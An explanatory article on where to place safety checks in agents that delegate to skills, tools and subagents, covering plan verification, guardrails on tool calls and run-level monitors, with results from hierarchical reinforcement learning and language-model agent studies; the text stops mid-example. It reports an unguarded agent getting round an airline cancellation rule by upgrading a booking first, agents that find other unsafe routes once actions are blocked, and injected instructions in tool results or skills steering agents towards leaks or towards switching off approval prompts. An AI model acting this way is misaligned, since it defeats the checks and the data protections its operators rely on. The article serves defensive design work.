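# Where safety checks belong in agents that delegate to skills, tools and subagents

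## How agents delegate, and the places a safety check can go

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by acting on its surroundings, observing the result and choosing the next action. Its surroundings may be a warehouse floor, a simulated city or a company's files and email accounts. Many agents divide their work among several parts. A planner decides what to do next and which part should do it, and learned routines, software tools or further agents carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than allocating tasks, because authority, responsibility and accountability move along with the work.

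Most agents also operate under safety constraints, limits that hold however useful it would be to break them. For example, a robot must not strike a person, and an office assistant must not send private data to strangers. Designers enforce these limits with safety checks, which include anything that can stop, change or flag an action because it would break a constraint. If one component makes every decision, the natural place for a check is between that component and the world. Delegation makes the placement less simple, because the planner may assign a reasonable task that another component does badly, or every component may behave well while the sequence of actions causes harm. Researchers have studied where to put the checks in two settings, hierarchical reinforcement learning and agents built on large language models, which have a similar structure but use different names for its parts.

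### Delegation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, write such a process as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

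J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constraint that depends on past actions, such as "send no email after opening a confidential file", fits the model only if the state includes whether the agent has opened such a file.

An agent that picks every motor command separately faces very long chains of decisions. The options framework, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999, lets it pick whole stretches of behaviour instead. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, gives approaching, grasping and opening a door as examples. An option is a triple:

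o = (I, π, β)

The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The internal policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The termination function β(s) gives the probability that the option ends when it reaches state s. A single action is an option that lasts one step, as *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) points out, so a planner can mix multi-step options with single actions.

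The planner in this setting is a high-level policy over options. It picks one of the options available in the current state and gives up control until that option ends. Its decisions come at irregular intervals, which makes its problem a semi-Markov decision process.

This surrender of control matters for safety. A check that runs only when the planner chooses will run once for what may be dozens of actions. Checking each action alone has the opposite weakness, which Ascari and colleagues illustrate with a car that accelerates towards a green light: the move may be safe at that moment and still leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red. They therefore define the safety of an option over its whole length, as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

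P(safe | s, o) = E[ ∏ₜ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Because the probabilities multiply, an option of twenty steps, each 99 per cent safe, is only about 82 per cent safe as a whole. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* also warns that termination alone does not show that an option had its intended effect. A grasping routine might stop because its time ran out, with the cup on the floor. A planner that assumed the routine had succeeded would then start the next option from the wrong situation.

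So far the agent has only a reward to maximise. A designer can subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour, but a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. The constrained Markov decision process, for which Ascari and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's work of 1999, keeps the two apart. Each step has a cost cₜ as well as a reward, and the total cost has a budget d:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

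Some versions discount the costs too. The constraint limits the average cost, so if each leaked record costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that leaks one record in every hundred runs satisfies it exactly. A rule without exceptions needs a budget of zero. The budget also covers the whole trajectory, so options that are each well within it can exceed it together. For example, five options with an expected cost of 0.004 each add up to 0.02, double a budget of 0.01.

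Lagrangian methods are a common way to train under such a constraint, and Ascari and colleagues include one among their baselines. Training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the average cost exceeds the budget. The resulting policy tends to stay within budget, but the method provides no way to stop an individual action once the agent is running.

### Delegation in language-model agents

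A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The software that lets it do so is called the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for programming work, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They divide each into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of other agents, and extensions. The harnesses vary widely. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system, has roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, which runs shell commands. The Claude Code source they examined, a snapshot from March 2026, has 43 tools.

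Nine of the eleven use the same basic loop. The harness builds a prompt, calls the model, executes the tool calls in the model's reply, adds the results to the prompt and starts again.

For example, an office agent might work at a company that sells software jointly with an outside partner. An employee asks the agent to write a report on last quarter's joint sales and email it to the partner. The agent has a skill for reading company files, a tool for sending email and a subagent for web research. Throughout the task, it must follow the rule that customer records cannot leave the company.

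The harness sends the request, its own standing instructions and a list of the available tools and skills to the main model, which acts as planner. The model returns a plan: read the sales files, research the market, draft the report, send it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, describes a plan as a one-time product of reasoning that needs further interpretation before anything can run. The planner can revise the plan after every new result, and nothing in the basic loop forces later steps to match it.

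To read the files, the planner uses a skill, an installable bundle of instructions and scripts. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills, typically as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, and eight of those nine show the model only a short description until it needs the rest. Jiang and colleagues define a skill by a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for when it ends, and an interface through which other components call it. They draw the parallel with options and add the interface. The larger difference for safety is that a trained option's policy is a fixed function that someone can at least run and measure, while a skill's policy may be a page of English whose effect depends on the model that reads it.

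Here the page leads to a tool call. A tool is a function outside the model with a fixed interface, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments, here the path of a spreadsheet. The harness runs the function and puts the spreadsheet's contents into the next prompt. Suppose the spreadsheet lists sales by customer, with names and contact details. The planner will now write its report from text that includes customer records. No rule has been broken yet, because nothing has left the company.

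Next the planner passes the market research to a subagent, a second model run with its own prompt and loop. Passing a task to a subagent is a handoff, and so is returning the result. Harnesses differ in how much information a handoff carries and in which permissions a subagent inherits. Codex can give a subagent the full conversation or only its last few turns. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, starts its subagents on a fresh conversation and returns only a summary to the planner. A planner that receives only a summary has no record of what the subagent typed into a search engine. If the task description named the company's largest customers, the subagent could include those names in a search query before anyone had drafted an email.

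Finally, the planner writes the report and makes one more tool call, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness sends the message. The run ends when the model replies without making another call.

Carelessness alone can cause a leak here, but an attacker could also cause one. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one agent queries a database and another emails a summary of the result. A malicious instruction in that result could steer the agents towards private records or an unauthorised recipient.

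### Four places for a check

The designers of the office agent could check the plan before anything runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other agents that act physically, describes planning-stage guardrails that reason about the consequences of the whole plan before the first action. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a check on the planner's choice of option.

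Designers could instead build the constraint into the parts. A file-reading skill might strip out customer columns, an email tool might refuse outside addresses, and an option might be trained to have a low expected cost. This requires access to the part. Kachuee and colleagues distinguish agents whose running loop a designer can observe and interrupt from opaque ones, such as a third-party service that takes requests and returns answers. An outside party can check an opaque agent only at its boundary.

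That boundary, the call or handoff, is the third place for a check. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a typical design for a call check. The check intercepts each proposed tool call before execution, receives the current plan, the call and its arguments, and passes the call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback so the agent can try again. After a set number of failed attempts, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. In robots, the equivalent guardrails check each low-level action just before it happens. They have the richest information about the immediate situation, but they must keep pace with the robot's control loop.

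Last, a check can cover the whole run by keeping a record of the trajectory and judging each new action against it. *DreamGuard* (2026) explains that an action may look harmless on its own but still contribute to a hazardous outcome because of what came before it.

In the office example the four places differ as follows.

| Place | Information within reach | Information out of reach |
|---|---|---|
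| The plan | Internal sales files and an outside recipient appear in the same plan | What the files contain; the planner has not opened them yet |
| The part | The file-reading skill handles the customer columns; the email tool handles the address and the text | The skill has no information about where the text will go, and the email tool none about where it came from |
| The call or handoff | The file path, the task text for the subagent, the recipient and body of the email | The origin of a sentence in the email, unless the harness keeps track of it; searches inside an opaque subagent |
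| The whole run | The opening of the customer spreadsheet, the table in the draft and the outgoing email, in order | Whatever the record leaves out, such as a subagent's steps when only its summary comes back |

The same trade-off appears in deployed software. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared controls at positions ranging from gateways in front of an agent's tools to the kernel, the core of the operating system. They conclude that a control's position determines which actions reach it and what it can inspect. A gateway reads tool requests in full, but only those that pass through it. A monitor in the kernel can cover far more of the agent's activity, but it works with file paths and network addresses and cannot tell which tool or task an event belongs to. No single position gave both wide coverage and the full context of each action. In their results, "checked" means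 only that an action crossed a control point, and the control may still have made the wrong decision.

### What a check needs

A check in the right place can still fail if it lacks information. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that tests tool calls against formally specified policies, separates whether a call is well-formed from whether the policy permits it. Permission may depend on earlier actions, the state of the database behind the tool, what the user has already seen or a previous authorisation. The office agent's last call has a valid address and body, but whether it breaks the rule depends on a spreadsheet that the agent opened several steps earlier.

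The check also needs the power to stop the action, and designs differ in how much power they give it. Kachuee and colleagues use four responses: allow the event, return feedback to the agent without blocking, pause for the user's confirmation, or block. If several safeguards disagree about an event, the strictest response applies. Feedback suits a correctable mistake, but it is weak protection when the agent is emailing an outside address, because the agent may send the email anyway.

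A check's independence from what it examines is harder to define and comes in degrees. LEANGUARD leaves the decision to a policy runtime separate from the language model that proposes the action. Kachuee and colleagues use a language model as judge, but a different one from the model that acts. One of the analysers in the OpenHands harness is less independent because it has the agent rate the risk of its own actions, though OpenHands pairs it with rule-based analysers. A model that has misread a spreadsheet as harmless will probably also rate an email quoting it as harmless. A second model does not fully solve this if its only evidence is the first model's summary. Independence also includes protection against tampering. For example, Hermes has a setting that turns off its approval prompts, and it fixes that setting at startup so that a skill carrying an attacker's instructions cannot change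 it later.

### Before, during and after execution

Where a check is placed limits when it can run, which in turn limits what it can guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, sorts verification by when it happens.

Verification before execution checks the complete plan while there are still no actions to undo. Fifteen of the 38 studies take this approach, the largest group. It requires a complete plan, and most of these methods assume a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance. The office agent fits that assumption poorly because it decides what to ask its subagent only after reading the files. Inspecting a skill before installation is also a form of verification before execution, but it is harder because the inspector has no particular task to judge the skill against.

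Eight studies verify during execution, and seven of those describe systems that intervene as well as observe. A runtime check examines each action as it comes up, or looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can handle an agent that improvises. It cannot verify actions that the agent has not yet generated. When the office agent opens the customer spreadsheet, a runtime check has to allow or block the read before it is clear whether the contents will end up in an internal note or in the partner's inbox. If it allows the read, it must keep a record of it to use when the agent tries to send the email.

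Six studies verify after the fact, mostly with language models as judges. (The remaining nine, which include surveys, basic agent designs and work on training, have no defined moment for verification.) A check on the finished run can draw on the most complete evidence, and can trace a customer's name from the spreadsheet through the draft to the message. Dantas and colleagues consider it useful for auditing and later learning, but it comes too late to stop the email from reaching the partner.

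## The case for checking the plan

In the office agent, only the planner receives the whole task. The file-reading skill gets a path, and the email tool gets an address and a text. A subagent that receives one innocent-looking piece of a harmful request cannot identify the request's purpose from that piece. The argument is that constraints on how steps combine should therefore be checked where the planner combines them.

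Checking the plan can also catch a mistake before anything has run, when the agent only has to write another plan. Later, the mistake may be much harder to fix. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to set up a computer to run a Python project. The project's requirements do not mention an isolated environment, so the agent may change the Python version of the whole machine to get the code running. That fixes the immediate problem, and a check on this one action would probably pass it. But the package manager and critical system services depend on the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the operating system. A reviewer with the full plan could ask for an isolated environment first, which would take very little extra work.

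### Who holds the budget

The clearest argument for checking the plan is that every call can pass its own check while the whole run exceeds its budget. Suppose a robot has a total cost budget of 10, and its plan needs four calls to low-level routines, each correctly certified to cost at most 3. The run can then cost as much as 12.

A designer could tighten the certificates to 2.5 each, so that four of them add up to 10. But if one stretch of the route has to use 4 and the other three use 1 each, the tighter certificate rules out the route even though its total of 7 is well within the budget. Keeping a running total avoids both mistakes, because after one call uses 4, the other three can share the remaining 6.

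In principle, the planner could hold the total budget and give each call an allowance. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is hard when both levels learn. The planner would have to choose allowances that together stay within the budget, and the low-level policy would have to perform well under any allowance. They argue that existing methods can do neither. Their system, CoSHRL, leaves the whole budget with the planner. The low-level policy enforces no limit and instead learns to travel between nearby points and supplies an estimate of how much of the budget each trip will use.

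The estimate is a full probability distribution over costs, which matters for the next step. The planner in CoSHRL is a search algorithm. It grows a tree of waypoints from the starting position, sampling new points and connecting each to the tree by the shortest route it can find. Before it adds a segment, it combines the cost distributions of all the segments back to the start and accepts the new one only if

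CVaR_α(cost of the path so far) ≤ K

where K is the budget. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst share α of runs. With α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary expected cost. A low α makes the constraint much stricter than a limit on the average, because many cheap runs can no longer make up for a few terrible ones.

Combining the distributions also lets the planner accept routes that separate certificates would rule out. Take two independent segments, each with a 0.1 probability of a loss of 10 and otherwise no loss. The worst tenth of runs on either segment averages 10, so two separate certificates add up to 20. But in 100 runs of the whole route, about one has a loss on both segments and 18 have a loss on one. The worst ten runs are one with a total loss of 20 and nine with 10, which average 11, so a planner with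 a limit of 12 can take this route.

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with two hazardous areas, where each step inside a hazard counted as 1 against a budget. With budgets of 4, 7 and 10, the agent reached its goal in nearly every run and exceeded the budget in 4, 6 and 6 per cent of runs respectively. Two constrained methods without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal. The agent used the same low-level policy for all three budgets, because changing the budget changes only the search.

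In a version with random costs and a budget of 10, the share of runs over budget fell from 16 per cent at α = 0.9 to 7 per cent at α = 0.1. SORB, a similar planner without a constraint, went over budget in 30.5 per cent of runs. At the strictest setting, the worst tenth of runs still had an average cost of 12.11, which Lu and colleagues attribute to approximation in the learned distributions. They prove that their search returns only paths within the budget, but the proof applies to estimated costs, not the costs the robot actually incurs.

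### Scoring an option before choosing it

Many constraints are rules, such as "do not drive into a pedestrian", rather than budgets that limit a running total. For these, the planner needs an estimate of how likely each option is to finish without breaking the rule. Ascari and colleagues propose Probabilistic Option Shielding, which builds this estimate from an older technique for single actions.

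A shield is a component that blocks or discourages unsafe actions while an agent learns. Traditional shields need a complete model of the environment to give long-term guarantees. Probabilistic logic shielding, which Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a set of safety rules and some sensor readings. From a rule such as "it is unsafe to move into a cell that holds a pedestrian", it computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. It then adjusts the policy π:

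π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(safe | s, b) π(b | s)

The sum runs over all available actions b. Each action's original probability is multiplied by its safety, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1 again. The shield's weakness is that it typically checks only the next action. Designers could write rules about later steps, but they would need to describe how the environment changes, and the computation would become much slower.

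Ascari and colleagues instead apply the adjustment to whole options, whose safety they define as the expected product of the safeties of their steps. Computing that product directly would mean averaging over every route the option might take, so they break it into one step and a remainder:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here a is the action that option o picks in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, only the safety of the current step counts; otherwise, it is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

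For example, if an option always lasts three steps, with safeties of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, working backwards gives 0.90 for the last step, 0.855 for the last two, and about 0.85 for the whole option. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, the equation has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly from any starting guess reaches that solution in at most N rounds.

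The equation still contains an average over next states, and the agent does not know how likely each of them is. It learns the average from experience. A learned estimator, the safety critic, holds a current guess P̂(safe | s, o) for each state and option. After each observed step, training computes a target from the safety of the step just taken and the critic's guess for the next state:

y = P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) · ( β(sₜ₊₁) + (1 − β(sₜ₊₁)) · P̂(safe | sₜ₊₁, o) )

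It then moves the old guess part of the way towards y. With a guess of 0.80, a target of 0.60 and a step size of 0.1, the new guess is 0.78. Over many runs, a danger near the end of an option lowers the guesses for earlier and earlier states, until the guess also falls at the point where the planner can still choose something else. An option's safety does not depend on how often the planner picks it, so designers can also train the critic in advance on trajectories from any planner.

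The planner's choice then follows the same rule as before, with options in place of actions:

Π⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) Π(o | s) / Σ_q P(safe | s, q) Π(q | s)

Π(o | s) is the planner's original probability of choosing option o, and q runs over the available options. Suppose the planner picks a short route with probability 0.7 and a detour with probability 0.3, and the critic puts their chances of finishing safely at 0.5 and 0.95. Multiplying each route's two numbers gives 0.35 and 0.285, which add up to 0.635. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for the short route and 0.45 for the detour. The chance that the chosen option finishes safely rises from 0.635 to about 0.70.

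That is an improvement, but the planner still favors a route that goes wrong half the time. The rule makes less safe options less likely, but it removes an option only if its estimated safety is exactly zero. It also compares options only with each other, so if both routes had a safety of 0.1, the probabilities would stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent would still take a route that was almost certain to go wrong. To ban unsafe options, a designer has to add a minimum safety threshold.

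Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid, with ten random seeds per experiment. The agent had four options, each of which took it to the next intersection in a different compass direction. On the large map, a military zone was always off limits. In about half of the episodes, school was in session and pedestrians stood along the shortest route to the goal, so the best safe route was a long detour. A critic that learned during the task cut total violations by 87 per cent compared with an unshielded planner using the same options, and by 83 per cent compared with one that had a Lagrangian constraint. Those two planners were the only baselines that reliably solved the task. A critic trained in advance brought violations close to zero.

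The step-level shield also had few violations on the large map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. A smaller map allows a better comparison because every method solved it or came close. On this map, the agent repeated its last move with probability 0.3, so it had to turn away from pedestrians early. Option-level shielding had 75 per cent fewer violations than step-level shielding when the critic learned during the run, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic was pretrained. Some of that gap may come from the options themselves, since the step-level agent had to choose every move.

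This is good evidence for judging options before they start, but it does not make step-level checks unnecessary. The critic's only information about danger comes from the step-level rules, so any hazard the rules leave out is also missing from the option's score. The tests also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and they used predesigned options.

### Looking ahead with a world model

A safety critic gives the planner a single number for each option. A world model instead learns to predict the next state, and running it forward several steps produces an imagined rollout.

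*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, a system that uses rollouts. Its planner sets a subgoal every few steps, such as a position for a robot to reach. A cost model estimates the probability that the subgoal lies in a safe area, and training pushes the planner towards subgoals with a high probability. But the planner could still learn to place a subgoal in a safe spot behind an obstacle, which the low-level policy could reach only by a long route. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added a Lagrangian penalty on the estimated total cost until the end of the episode.

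The imagined rollouts help train the low-level policy. The world model simulates a random number of steps towards the subgoal, the cost model scores the final state, and the policy receives a penalty if that state is dangerous. The rollouts do not stop any action at run time.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a C-shaped maze. Each step too close to a wall counted as one violation, and the limit was 25. ITES reached the goal in 88 per cent of runs, with an average of 15.2 violations. SafeDreamer, a leading method with a world model but no hierarchy, averaged 13 violations and never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that the methods without a hierarchy that had few violations stayed safe mostly by standing still. In a harder maze, ITES succeeded in only 35 per cent of runs, again within the limit on average. The averages come from five random seeds,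 and the number of violations in the C-shaped maze varied by 17.3 either way, enough to exceed the limit.

They also removed the safety terms one level at a time. Keeping them only in the planner cut the safety cost substantially, which supports checking the plan. But the results varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

Language models can serve as the world model for agents that operate a computer. In SafePred, Chen and colleagues' system, a language model receives the current screen state, a proposed action, the user's task, the current plan and a list of safety policies. It predicts what the screen will show next and the likely effect on the rest of the task, such as an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate. If no proposed action is safe enough, the agent gets an explanation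 and rewrites its plan.

SafePred scored over 97.6 per cent on the safety measures of two benchmarks. On one of them, WASP, it also improved task performance by up to 21.4 per cent over guardrails that judge only the current action. However, the WASP result is little evidence of the value of foresight, because Chen and colleagues class all of the benchmark's attacks as short-term risks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested foresight more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four language models without predictions, with predictions as advice, and with predictions as a gate that could send an action back for revision. In digital workflows, the gate raised all four models' scores for following safety rules, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points out of 100, while advice alone lowered the scores of two. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised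 the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it from 28 to 21 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. The gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

Two other findings weaken the case for foresight. The predictions got considerably worse at longer horizons, which are the reason for making them. And when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, safety gains could still remain. Part of the benefit may simply come from making a model reconsider, which a designer could do with a simpler method.

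### Proving a plan correct

Unlike a prediction, a proof about a plan cannot be wrong if its assumptions hold, but nobody can write such a proof for a plan in English. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the planner write its plan in a small programming language, so that a verifier can check it before the agent calls any tool.

The work begins with a one-time setup for each domain, such as airline bookings. Every tool gets a contract, which states what must hold before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The company's policy becomes a set of logical formulas over the sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown any part of it:

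∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every cancellation c there must be an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. Other formulas restrict where data comes from. For example, a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation, so the model cannot make one up. A language model drafts the contracts and formulas, and people then compare them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the study's three benchmarks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

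When a request comes in, the planner writes a plan as a graph. The nodes are stages of the procedure, the arrows are tool calls, and conditions called guards determine which arrow to follow. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the policy, simplified, allows this within 24 hours of booking if the customer has not yet flown. The planner's draft looks up the reservation, computes how old the booking is, cancels if it is at most 24 hours old, and otherwise refuses. The draft's one mistake is that it never checks whether the customer has already flown.

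The verifier uses Dafny, an existing tool for proving programs correct. It tracks what must be true at each point on every path through the graph. After the lookup, it can assume what the lookup tool guarantees, and on the cancellation branch it can also assume that the booking is at most 24 hours old. From these facts it tries to prove that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every path obeys every policy formula. To check the formulas, it logs the calls along each path. The log for the cancellation path contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. The verifier reports which rule the plan breaks, and the planner tries again, up to eight times.

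Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, each with its own proof and contract. The planner can use a sub-plan like a tool. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no attempt passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, with a warning about the rules that remain unproved.

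A language model then carries out the plan, which it receives as a list of remaining steps that shrinks as results come in. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch is removed from the list. The model may still call tools that are not on the list, so a call check tests each proposed call, together with everything the agent has done so far, against the formulas. When the check blocks a call, it gives the reason, and the list shows a permitted way to continue. A strict mode for high-stakes work allows only the calls in the verified plan.

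He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 longer tasks with files and terminals from the Toolathlon benchmark. No Soteria run violated a formula, while the best comparison method avoided violations in 93 per cent of runs. Soteria also completed more tasks without violations than the best alternative for every model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent. Success rates on Toolathlon stayed low, between 9.3 and 18.6 per cent.

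The components were added one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which ones improved safety. A run counted as successful only if it completed the task and broke no rules.

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | GPT-5.4-mini: successful | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With formal verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
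| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the call check as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

In Soteria, verifying the plan improved safety only slightly. Most of the improvement came from the call check, whose perfect score is partly a result of the setup, because the check enforces the same formulas that are used to score it. Soteria therefore doesn't prove that checking the plan is enough.

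The plan does seem to help the agent finish the task. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the next call, it made the change in all of them.

Checking the plan can also catch omissions. One Toolathlon rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A check that only blocks calls can't enforce this rule, because a forgotten read produces no call to block. The verifier can require every path through the plan to include the read.

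The size of the gain in completed tasks is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8 per cent of tasks and AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules without a plan, completed 48.0 per cent. The confidence intervals for the two results overlap.

### Objections to relying on the plan

One problem is that plans change once results arrive. The office agent gets the names in the spreadsheet only when it opens the file. If it then changes its plan, a proof about the old plan does not apply to the new one.

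Defenders of plan checks have two replies. A plan can contain branches, so the office agent's plan could include a step that removes names if the spreadsheet has any. The planner can also write a new plan whenever the situation changes and submit it to the verifier, as Soteria does at each turn of a conversation. But branches cover only what the planner anticipated. Soteria also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier stage, so an instruction like "keep searching until two sources agree" is hard to express in a plan it would accept.

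Planning again costs money. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without any guardrail. On Toolathlon, where a single request needs a single plan, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97, because the agent wasted fewer steps. The objection is therefore strongest for long conversations and open-ended research. It is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a safety critic can score the options again from whatever state the agent ends up in, though the planner still has to wait for the current option to end.

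An agent can also execute a correct plan badly, and the evidence is clearly against relying on the plan alone. CoSHRL went over budget in a few per cent of runs, although every path it chose should have stayed within budget. It also assumes that the low-level policy nearly always reaches its waypoints. The ITES robot could break constraints on the way to safe subgoals, and Soteria needed its call check to get from 80 or 58 per cent to 100.

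The natural remedy is a further check closer to the action, such as a low-level safety filter that corrects a robot's motor commands. Adding one concedes that checking the plan is not enough for safety, but the plan check is still useful, because blocking actions one by one can leave an agent with no way to complete its task. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a runtime check blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on a single study. The call checks in the Soteria study did much better, with success rates of up to 56 per cent on the airline tasks, so the size of the problem must depend heavily on the setup.

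A proof cannot rule out a harm that the specification omits. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models kept the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases when translating ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language. Such translations are usually well-formed, so the mistake is easy to miss, and the verifier then proves the wrong statement. Soteria relies on people to catch these errors, but He and colleagues still had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones while auditing their results.

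Every kind of check needs some account of what counts as harm, and two dozen formulas are at least short enough to read and repair. But people will probably trust a proof more than a model's opinion, so a gap in the formulas may go unnoticed for longer.

One run in the same study shows what such a gap could look like. An agent without a guardrail was asked to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The airline's policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, so the agent upgraded the reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark's automatic scoring gave the run full credit. Soteria's call check would have stopped this run, because the agent also had not checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and then checked for flown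 flights would satisfy both cancellation formulas.

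## The case for checking each skill and tool

An airline could close this loophole by putting a check in the cancellation tool. The tool would look up the booking's history and refuse to cancel any reservation upgraded within the past day. The agent then couldn't cancel such a booking, whatever its plan, and the same limit would apply to a second agent or a human clerk who used the tool.

Supporters of building constraints into each skill and tool argue that harm begins when a tool sends an email or a motor turns, whereas plans and proofs only describe what an agent is going to do. A limit built into the tool or skill holds even if the planner has misread the task or an attacker has steered the planner. The limit is also reusable, because a designer can test the component once and then use it with a new planner.

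Checking each skill works better for some constraints than for others. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative ones, which limit a total, such as the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charger. A low-level controller can keep a robot two metres from people on its own, but it cannot enforce a limit on a total that other parts of the system also add to, which is why CoSHRL has the planner enforce its budget.

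### Keeping a robot inside a safe set

Control engineers have the most exact version of this idea. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes safety with a function h(x) of the system's state x. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) is zero at its boundary. The goal is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

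One way to achieve this is to forbid h from ever decreasing, but then a robot ten metres from a wall could not take a single step towards it. Ames and colleagues let h fall, as long as it falls more and more slowly near the edge:

ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If every state has at least one available command that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function.

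The condition becomes a safety filter when it stands between a controller and the motors. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form, with α as a positive number:

u*(x) = argmin_u ‖u − u_nom(x)‖²  subject to  ∇h(x)ᵀ( f(x) + B(x)u ) ≥ −α h(x)

The controller proposes the command u_nom. The left side of the condition is ḣ written out, where f(x) describes how the state changes by itself and B(x) describes the effect of a command. The filter sends the permitted command u* closest to u_nom, so a safe proposal passes unchanged.

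For example, suppose a robot drives down a corridor towards a person, and it must stop at a line two metres short of them. Let h be the distance to the line in metres, and let the command u be the robot's forward speed. Driving forward reduces the distance, so ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 and a controller that always proposes 1.5 metres per second, the filter does the following:

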